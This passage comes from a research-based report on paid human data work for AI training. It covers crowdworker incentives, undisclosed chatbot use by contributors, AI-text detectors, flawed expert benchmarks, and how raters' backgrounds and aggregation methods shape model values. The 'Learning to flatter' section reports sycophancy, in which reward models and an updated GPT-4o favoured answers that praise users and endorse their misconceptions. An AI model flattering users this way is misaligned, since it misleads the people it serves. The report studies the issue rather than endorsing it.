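| Spotting differences between images | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers a minute | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No clear gain (accuracy was already 95%) |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No clear gain (accuracy was 75%) |

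A bonus seems to help when extra effort improves the result. Someone who reads an article twice will find more errors, but someone who can't make out a word in a recording may not understand it even for an extra dollar. By this reasoning, a bonus might improve a lawyer's rubric if she would otherwise skip the last check, but it can't give her knowledge of a branch of law she never practised.

The size of the bonus also matters. A five-cent bonus had little effect on proofreading, and each additional dollar led people to find about 1.4 more errors. In another proofreading experiment, described by UCLA Anderson Review, raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increased the share of people who earned it from 21% to 36% when basic pay was low. When basic pay was $1, a larger bonus raised the share only from 34% to 37%.

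Unlike Mason and Watts, Ho and colleagues also found that an unconditional extra dollar improved proofreading about as much as the bonus did. The bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it. Average pay was $0.97 with the bonus, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar. They suggest that people on Mechanical Turk worry that a client will reject their work and refuse to pay, and that higher pay gives them more to lose. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found even one error, people found 1.5 fewer errors. Higher pay may have made no difference in earlier studies because the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear how much work was enough.

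This experiment weakens the argument that insecurity produces bad data, since guaranteeing payment made the work worse. But people given the guarantee also learned that almost no effort was required, and the task took only a few minutes, so the result doesn't show how well a lawyer works when she spends months unsure whether she will have work the next day.

Good work is also harder to reward when nobody knows the right answer. Ho and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they could count the ones people found. A lab that buys preference comparisons has no list of correct answers, and it can't observe how carefully someone compared two answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies one solution, mixing in some questions with known answers and basing the bonus on those.

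Attention checks can reveal bad work without preventing it. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers. They screened participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a simple attention check, but only 24% passed. Two language models also passed, so the check can't distinguish an attentive person from one who pastes in a chatbot's answer.

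### Extra work and shorter deadlines

The design of a task can affect the quality of the data more than a bonus does. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for carbon emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, and this made them more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses had no consistent effect. People's attitude to AI was the best predictor of their performance, and sceptics caught more errors.

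This is good evidence that a working condition can damage data, because the researchers assigned the extra work at random. A fixed fee per task could do similar damage if a contributor has to write a paragraph each time she objects to a chatbot's answer, because she earns more per hour if she finds nothing wrong.

Long sessions may also affect how people label data. In his thesis, Beck found that people became less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. The effect was small and could reflect fatigue, habituation or a better understanding of the instructions.

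The evidence on deadlines is weaker. The retail expert in Dzieza's account asked chatbots how to change a request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI, and had it rewrite anything that did. The request may still have been useful to the lab if the model really failed it. Chris, the television writer, worked unpaid because of his deadlines, and the lab may have received perfectly good data. Short deadlines plausibly make expert data worse, but these accounts can't establish that because nobody compared the same work under different time limits.

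Mercor's *Incentive Structures* blames poor quality on labs that pay vendors by the task. It argues that vendors then gain by finding the cheapest workers and reviewing as little as possible. That makes sense, although Mercor has an interest in how labs pay. But hourly pay doesn't remove the pressure, since Mercor's own contributors are paid by the hour and still described shrinking time limits.

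### How many contributors use chatbots?

Workers were using AI models to do their tasks before the trade in expert data began. Annotators who spoke to The Verge for its earlier investigation were exchanging tips on how to do this. In 2023, Veselovsky and co-authors estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task.

Xu and Malkin made newer measurements in July and August 2025, recording what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use by participants who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted text for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. They couldn't confirm these suspicions.

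| Survey | Platform | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 0% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 84% |
| 5 minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | at least 27% |

Each row represents about 50 people, so the differences between the Prolific surveys involve only a few participants. The difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. Pay can't explain it, because everyone received $15 an hour. Nor can reputation scores, because clients had approved more than 98% of each participant's past work. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or that one person was using several accounts.

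Blocking the paste function in one survey reduced suspected chatbot use, but about 29% of the answers were irrelevant or little more than "yes" or "no".

A 2025 survey that Xu and Malkin cite found that 34% of participants admitted using a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers instead for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. This doesn't show what share of workers used chatbots, and some researchers may have missed it. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using AI to answer it.

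Most of these figures come from people doing short tasks for small sums. A physician on a well-paid project has more to lose if a vendor catches her cheating, but she also gains more from finishing a long task quickly. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that keeping out AI-generated material was a constant battle. 硅星人 mentions unconfirmed reports of experts in China putting their names on machine-generated data, but neither account gives a rate.

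Bonuses could lead workers to use chatbots more often. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption and Labor Productivity*, Han and Yi (2026) paid 289 people, mostly students in Beijing, to edit a news article, predict which videos would be popular and divide a charity's budget. Of these, 208 could use a chatbot for a small fee. With fixed pay, they used it for 45% of tasks. Pay that rose with performance increased this by about 15 percentage points, and a contest with prizes by about 12. The increase was largest for editing. There was no clear increase for the video predictions, where people expected the chatbot to help less.

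The rules allowed this chatbot use, and people with access did better work. But the experiment complicates the older findings on bonuses, because a worker who would once have read an article twice to earn an extra dollar may now paste it into a chatbot instead. That is fine if the buyer wants an article without spelling errors, but not if the buyer is paying for the worker's own judgement.

### Three answers for the price of one

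Labs and vendors often ask several people the same question and use the majority's answer. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question about a contract, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three annotators answer independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two of them instead paste in the same chatbot's answer, and the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, those two always outvote the third, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. At $1 an answer, the lab has paid $3 for the accuracy it could have had from one annotator for $1.

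The usual check, agreement between annotators, would make this dataset look better. Two independent annotators agree 68% of the time (both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4%). When two people paste the same answer, average agreement between pairs rises to about 79%, while accuracy falls by almost ten points.

If workers paste answers from a better chatbot, one that is right 95% of the time, the majority vote is more accurate than if they had answered honestly. But the lab could have got those answers directly from the chatbot for a fraction of a cent, and it no longer has an independent human answer to check the chatbot against.

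Discarding bad answers also makes data more expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people with language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Locally recruited students cost $68.75 per 100, less than the crowdworkers' final cost, because the researchers didn't have to pay for a large amount of discarded work.

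### Detection and false accusations

Buyers can look for signs of chatbot use in the text or in the way a person produced it. Either method can lead them to accuse honest people.

Velutharambath and colleagues found that, for researchers who had noticed chatbot use, the most common clues were AI-sounding style and unusually fast completion. Yet in Xu and Malkin's surveys, suspected users typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. People who judge by speed may therefore catch careless workers and miss many chatbot users. The consequences for workers can be serious, since 39% of the researchers who noticed chatbot use rejected submissions and 16% withheld payment.

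AI-writing detectors vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by people whose first language wasn't English. Among texts written before ChatGPT was widely available, the share wrongly labelled as AI ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Professional human editing raised one detector's error rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

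Commercial detectors can do much better on untouched human writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither wrongly flagged any. But when the researchers had a model polish human-written abstracts, the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of them. When they ran AI text through a program designed to disguise it, the detectors caught less than 4% of it.

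Suppose a vendor has 1,000 contributors, of whom 80 paste in chatbot answers, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest people. (Zero errors in 306 texts can't rule out a rate that high.) If the detector catches 80% of the cheats, it flags 64 of them and about 9 honest people. If all the cheats disguise their text and the detector catches only 4% of them, it flags about 3 cheats and the same 9 honest people, so about three quarters of the people it flags are innocent. Innocent people who lose their accounts without an explanation have no way to point out the mistake.

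A contributor who writes in her second language is particularly at risk of being mistaken for a fraud. She may work out the legal advice herself and use a chatbot only to tidy the English. This does little harm to a lab that wants her legal judgement, but an AI-text detector may still flag her work.

Records of how someone wrote an answer are stronger evidence, and Xu and Malkin recommend analysing keystrokes. But a person can photograph a question and retype the chatbot's reply, and collecting these records requires close monitoring, which contributors already resent. A vendor could instead ask a contributor suspected of cheating to explain her rubric, which takes longer but tests whether she has the expertise the lab paid for.

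### Do models get worse when they train on model output?

Vendors have another reason to ban chatbots. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each generation trains on the previous one's output, and that rare cases disappear first. They called this effect model collapse.

Suppose one in a hundred supply-contract disputes involves a flood, and a model learns from 100 human answers that include one such dispute. The model then writes 100 answers to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions a flood is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the successor has no example to learn from. After ten generations, the chance that floods have disappeared from the answers is more than 80%.

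The usual reply is that labs keep their human data. If every generation also trains on the original 100 answers, the flood stays in the training set. In one of their language-model experiments, Shumailov and co-authors found that the model got only slightly worse when they kept a tenth of the original data. Labs also deliberately train on model output that they score with rubrics. This differs from copying the model's answers unchecked, because a rubric brings in information from outside the model.

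A few pasted answers are therefore unlikely to ruin a model. The more likely harm is that the lab pays for a lawyer's knowledge and doesn't get it. Although old human data can stop a model from forgetting about floods, it can't teach the model about a type of dispute it doesn't cover. Undisclosed AI use also makes it harder for a lab to keep a healthy mix of human and AI data, because the lab can't tell how much of its "human" data came from people.

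### Errors that experts missed

Expert review doesn't guarantee good data. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software problems. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set. In one case, the grading tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

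OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

OpenAI traces many of the faults to the tasks' source, which was records of programmers working together. The programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change, not to recognise every correct solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to build new tests for this purpose, which would require more paid expert work. That isn't evidence that the earlier experts were badly treated, and the audits don't list the reviewers' pay or deadlines as a cause of the faults.

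Questions written by experts from scratch also have problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors in 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, and in 30 of 50 questions from a test in condensed-matter physics. Removing the faulty questions from the first test raised one model's average score from 47% to 79%. *HLE-Verified* (2026), another attempt to correct Humanity's Last Exam, cites an estimate that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

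Some of this could happen even if every contributor were well paid and careful, because of the demand for questions that models fail. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key. A good model correctly answers 90% of the 950 sound questions, so it fails 95 of them. It is also marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. If the lab keeps only the questions the model failed, 50 of the remaining 145 are faulty, which raises the error rate from 5% to 34%. OpenAI's audit of 138 often-failed tasks had the same bias, so its 59.4% figure can't be applied to all 500 tasks.

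The same selection could make short deadlines more harmful. A contributor who has to stump a model in three and a half hours may submit an ambiguous question, and if the model's answer differs from hers, she appears to have stumped it. A vendor could measure how often this happens by randomly assigning contributors either three and a half or eight hours for a task, then paying other experts to check the questions without telling them which deadline applied.

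## Do the people who are hired shape the model's values?

An expert can correct a faulty physics question, but there is no agreed correct answer to how a chatbot should advise someone who is considering an abortion. When labs pay people to judge answers to questions like the second, the raters' politics, religion and taste may influence a model with millions of users. The extent of that influence depends on whom a lab hires, what it tells them to look for, how it combines their judgements and what else it trains the model on.

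### The raters and their instructions

OpenAI surveyed the forty or so contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT, and 19 replied. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

However, OpenAI wanted these people to apply its researchers' preferences rather than their own opinions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that the researchers wrote "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers also wrote the instructions, settled difficult cases in a shared chat room and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne, a philosopher, calls this "extension", because raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to read.

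In 2022, Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and it didn't select them for agreement. Coyne classes this as "evidence", meaning that designers can learn something new from the raters' judgements. Under a third arrangement, "authority", a representative group has some right to decide how the model behaves, whether or not the designers like the result.

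The three arrangements treat a dissenting rater differently. Under extension, she has made a mistake and the lab can overrule her, whereas under authority the lab would be wrong to do so. Labs seldom say which arrangement they intend. OpenAI told its contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that such an instruction leaves people guessing whose standard to apply. One rater may follow what she takes to be company policy while another follows her own conscience, and the lab ends up with a mixture of both.

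### One score for people who disagree

Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater. Nobody counted votes, and the pooling took place inside the reward model, which had to fit a single set of scores to the choices of many people. The usual formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If people prefer A at a rate *p*, the score gap that fits their choices is rA − rB = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

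*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Answer A says healing takes time, and answer B offers the support of her faith. Suppose raters in group 1 prefer A 90% of the time and raters in group 2 prefer it 20% of the time. If 70% of raters come from group 1, the pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. The table shows what happens when only the recruitment changes.

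| Raters from group 1 | Pooled preference for A | Reward gap (rA − rB) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | +0.80 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 |

The model learns to favour the secular answer when 70% of raters come from group 1 and the religious answer when 30% do, even though each rater's views are the same in both cases. The reward model also doesn't distinguish between raters who are divided and raters who all have the same mild preference. It would learn the same gap of +0.80 if every rater preferred A 69% of the time.

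If the lab asks three raters from the first pool about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 77% of the time and the gap widens from 0.80 to 1.22.

Further training can then turn a modest preference into near-uniform behaviour. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised formula in which the chance that the finished model gives an answer is proportional to its chance before training multiplied by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. If the model gave A and B equally often before training, it will give A 69% of the time with β = 1, matching the raters. With β = 5 it will give A 98% of the time, and people in group 2 will hardly ever see the answer they prefer.

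Even when applicants are diverse, a strict entrance test can select people who make similar judgements. Suppose the designers prefer A, and applicants must agree with them on at least eight of ten questions like this one. About 93% of applicants from group 1 would pass, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 from group 2. Even if 70% of applicants came from group 2, nearly everyone hired would be from group 1. Real tests exclude fewer people from group 2 because they include many questions on which the groups agree.

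### Experiments that change the raters

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues provided early evidence on real models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of models trained with human feedback had shifted towards those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, and one OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

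The researchers noted that this shift resembled the profile of the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young graduates. But the companies had also changed the instructions and the example answers between the two kinds of model, so the comparison can't show that the raters caused the shift. Showing that would require changing only the raters.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did this. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more so than white participants. (These figures come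 from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale.)

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and repeated this with seven models. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made answers less toxic by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, as did training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants'.

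This is good evidence that raters affect a model's behaviour, but the effects are small. It does not show that some groups give better data. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results, so a group could score higher because its judgments were closer to GPT-4o-mini's. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a lab that knows someone's sex or politics still can't predict much about how they will rate a particular answer.

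The way the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than the identity of the raters:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The amount of data may explain part of the pattern, because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers and requiring full agreement discards most of the dataset. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one label per answer, as a majority vote does. When a minority of raters flag an answer as offensive, their ratings lower its average but don't change the majority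 vote.

Other evidence suggests that groups often agree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in a range of scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. Raters of different nationalities, ages and sexes chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. An average over many scenarios can hide opposite views on particular ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that new raters will always bring new values. Recruitment matters most on questions where the groups a lab might hire from disagree.

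### Choosing from a narrow menu

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers had generated three of these with a language model and selected them to differ in values, such as secular versus traditional or self-expression versus security.

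People within every country differed widely. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models, which nearly always answered in English with secular values and an emphasis on self-expression. By the researchers' measure, these answers suited only 41% of people.

This limits what a lab can learn from its raters. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. A religious rater who sees four secular answers will pick the best-written one, and the lab will record that she preferred a secular answer. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

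In another experiment, the researchers trained models to favour particular values, using an AI judge in place of raters who held those values. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models beat the originals about as often as chance would predict. With the more varied sets, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. A lab could hire a perfectly representative group of raters and still learn almost nothing about their values if the answers it showed them were too similar.

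Zhang and colleagues used the varied sets to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of preference comparisons. The table compares it with two earlier datasets. Anthropic released the first in 2022. Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors built the second, PRISM, in 2024 by recording conversations that people from 75 countries had with 21 models.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Can researchers tell which rater made each choice? |
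|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | No |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 27,172 | Yes |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | 233,319 | Yes |

In Anthropic's dataset, the average rater made almost 1,500 comparisons, so a few people's tastes could strongly influence the data. The Community Alignment raters made about 65 each. A data-labelling platform hired them and paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education, far more than most annotators earn. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagreed instead of treating each choice as correct. Researchers can use Community Alignment to train models on different groups' preferences, but its release doesn't show that any commercial model has changed.

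### Do developers matter more than raters?

Raters make their comparisons late in a model's training, when many of its values may already be in place. Christian and colleagues took reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models and had each one score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same human preferences to train reward models on both Llama and Gemma. The Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version favored variations of "Love".

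The researchers then trained their own reward models, using the same comparisons and settings for both families. The gap narrowed during training but remained after 77,000 comparisons. Around 100,000 removed most of it, though a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point. Single words are a crude measure of values, and these were small models. Even so, training on the same raters' judgments produced different values because the starting models differed.

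The starting model also affects the result of the later reinforcement learning. In the example with β = 5, a model that initially gave the secular answer half the time went on to give it 98% of the time. With the same reward, a model that started at 1% would have reached only 36%.

Example answers seem to matter even more than comparisons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, throughout post-training. They first trained models to imitate answers from one of two public datasets. The first dataset contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. A small Llama model trained on it became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The second dataset is machine-written and leans towards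 supportive answers. The same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration when trained on it instead.

The researchers then trained these models on two widely used sets of preference comparisons. One training method raised support on climate change by 27 points, but most of the other shifts were much smaller. The researchers report that the training did little to change the models' positions, which slightly overstates the result. They explain that the two answers in a typical comparison take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. When they built comparisons in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, one method raised support for immigration by 53 points. So comparisons can change a model's values, but only if the answers take different positions.

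Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), the team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text and trained them on Gemini's example answers alone. These models behaved much like the finished products on tests of safety and alignment. The team limits the claim to Gemini and says it may not hold for later versions.

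These findings don't rule out that hired people influence a model's values through the examples they write. InstructGPT's contractors, for instance, wrote many of its examples. Experts who write golden outputs today may therefore have more influence on a model's values than the people who compare answers, at least when the experts' examples touch on contested subjects. But labs also use models to write examples, and both the models and the human writers usually follow the lab's guidelines.

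Written principles give developers more direct control. Coyne notes that the principles a model applies in Constitutional AI tend to be specific enough to reflect the designers' preferences, whereas an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" leaves most of the decision to the rater. OpenAI went further in 2024 with deliberative alignment, a method in which models learn the text of the company's safety rules and reason about them before they answer. The training examples for this method need no human-written answers or labels.

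Written principles still have to be interpreted. If developers instruct the judging model to prefer the less offensive answer, how it applies the word "offensive" depends on the text it was trained on and on any human judgements in its earlier training. Developers decide more than they did in 2022, and most raters probably now have little influence over a model's stated position on abortion or immigration. Raters have more influence over the features that do vary between the answers they compare, such as tone, word choice and willingness to disagree with a user.

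### Learning to flatter

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and co-authors examined about 15,000 human comparisons of answers from Anthropic's dataset. They used a language model to label features of each answer, such as whether it was truthful, well written or in agreement with the user, and then tested which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors.

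They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. When a user stated one, the reward model scored a well-written answer that endorsed it above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but for the most persuasive misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher almost half the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions became harder to spot. Some of the flattery was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings aren't its only source.

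Users can also teach a model to flatter without being hired, because they have good reason to give high ratings to responses that praise them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

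Working conditions might add to the problem. A rater with a few minutes per comparison can quickly see that an answer is polite and confident, but may not have time to check whether it is true. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such conditions could systematically change what raters reward, and proposes a way to audit datasets for this effect. It presents the effect as plausible and testable but not established.

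If short deadlines lead raters to reward agreement, hiring more raters would do little to fix the problem, because people who share a deadline tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 raters judge an answer and any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1. Their average is about as reliable as that of nine independent raters, by the standard formula 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1). A lab could test for the effect by giving randomly chosen raters twice as long and checking whether they reward agreement less often.

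### Did raters' dialect produce "delve"?

Otherwise similar answers also differ in word choice. The word "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in scientific abstracts in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024, probably because scientists had begun to write with ChatGPT. A column in the Guardian suggested that the word is common in Nigerian English and that low-paid raters in Africa had taught it to the model.

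Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for "delve" and 20 other overused words in collections of text from different varieties of English and found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety. This is weak evidence against the theory because most of the collections contain only about a million words. Before ChatGPT, "delve" appeared only about 0.6 times per million words even in scientific abstracts, so a collection that size might not contain it at all. The check could therefore reveal only a very large difference between varieties.

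Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts. When one abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, people tended to prefer the other. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and the participants may have been reacting to that. The experiment is weak evidence of what raters preferred before ChatGPT came out.

For a larger experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recruited 400 people in Global South countries where English is widely used. About 90% lived in Africa, and pay averaged $15 an hour. Participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length, one of which contained more of the words that a Llama model had begun to overuse after post-training. They chose that abstract 52.4% of the time.

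A preference that small could matter, since training can amplify it. By the earlier formula, with β = 5, a model that used to produce the two kinds of text equally often would produce the wordier kind 62% of the time. But the preference may not exist. The main statistical test treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, although the same people rated many pairs. A regression in the paper that allows for this has a margin of error from about 49% to 56%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

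Even a firm result wouldn't support the claim about dialect. Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract that contained "delve", to avoid the same suspicion as before, and they tested no comparison group from Britain or the United States. They leave open whether the raters' age, their location or the task itself is responsible. People anywhere who skim an unfamiliar text may take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality. The Llama model had also learned from example answers during post-training, and could have picked up the words from those rather than from raters' feedback. Human feedback may well have contributed to the overuse, but no one has shown that African English did.

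### Asking people for their values

In the projects described so far, values entered the model as a by-product of other work. A few developers have instead asked the public directly which values a model should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the country in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform, where they voted on each other's proposed rules and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

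The organisers faced the same pooling problem that arises in training a reward model, but they used a different method. Polis groups people who vote alike, then multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. In the example of the grieving user, a rule favouring the secular answer would score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a rule favouring the religious one 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A rule that 70% of each group supported would score 0.49 and beat both. The result doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so recruiting more people from group 1 wouldn't change it as long as the platform still recognised both groups. However, rules on divisive subjects tend to drop out, which leaves the model without guidance where people disagree most.

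About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, people found them about equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. This is unusually direct evidence that public input can change a model, though the change was modest. Anthropic's staff also influenced the public constitution, since they removed duplicates and rewrote the public's statements in a form suitable for training.

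In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey about its Model Spec, a document it had already written to set out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with the Model Spec's recommendations, found that they mostly agreed, and revised the document where it accepted the participants' criticism. The survey changed the text of the rules, which is easier to verify than a change in the model's behaviour. OpenAI decided which criticisms to accept, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

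Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to find the values behind people's opinions by asking about their lives. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which OpenAI helped to fund, they recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each person considered how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot interviewer then asked about times when the person had faced a similar choice or helped someone who had. It turned the answers into a short "values card" describing what someone with that value pays attention to.

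Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another and judged whether each person had become wiser. Klingefjord and co-authors combined these judgements into a map, called a moral graph, with arrows from each value to the ones people thought wiser. A value near the top could guide a model's answer in that kind of situation. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose to the top, even though nobody had named those people as experts. About 89% of participants thought the final map was fair, even if their own value hadn't come first.

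This method uses personal stories very differently from an app that buys recordings, because the card records what the story taught the person and can leave out most of the private detail. But a language model writes the card, and its tendencies may affect how it describes someone's values. The paper also tested the map without training a model on it. A lab would still have to decide which situations to ask about and what to do where the arrows conflict.

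Another approach is to let contributors decide what the labels mean. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reimagining Data Work* that small groups of researchers and developers usually write annotation instructions, which annotators must treat as correct. They ran workshops where journalists and activists worked together to label news reports about violence against women. Participants' knowledge of different countries enriched the labels, but the group still needed some shared definitions, which Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus".

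The contributors to Tattle's Hindi dataset had a similar role. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that the contributors helped to choose sexual crimes as one of the dataset's two subjects and covered forms of abuse that a translated English test would miss. The 2,000 prompts were for a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The contributors' judgement will affect what a chatbot tells people in Hindi only if a lab runs the benchmark and fixes the answers that fail.

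## What have laws, lawsuits and worker organising changed?

Tattle's contributors could help choose their dataset's subject because Tattle let them. People who work for an ordinary vendor usually need a legal right, or enough bargaining power to demand better terms. The costs they bear raise several legal questions:

| Cost to the contributor | Legal question |
|---|---|
| Unpaid waiting, no minimum wage or overtime | Is she an employee or an independent contractor? |
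| Distress from violent or sexual material | Who has to protect her health, and does that duty extend to contractors? |
| Monitoring, identity checks and recordings of her life | Did she validly agree to this use of her data, and can she change her mind? |
| Low pay or unfair dismissal by a vendor | Can she hold the lab responsible too? |

Employee status gets the most attention in American courts, because the minimum wage, overtime and much of safety law depend on it.

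### Employee or contractor?

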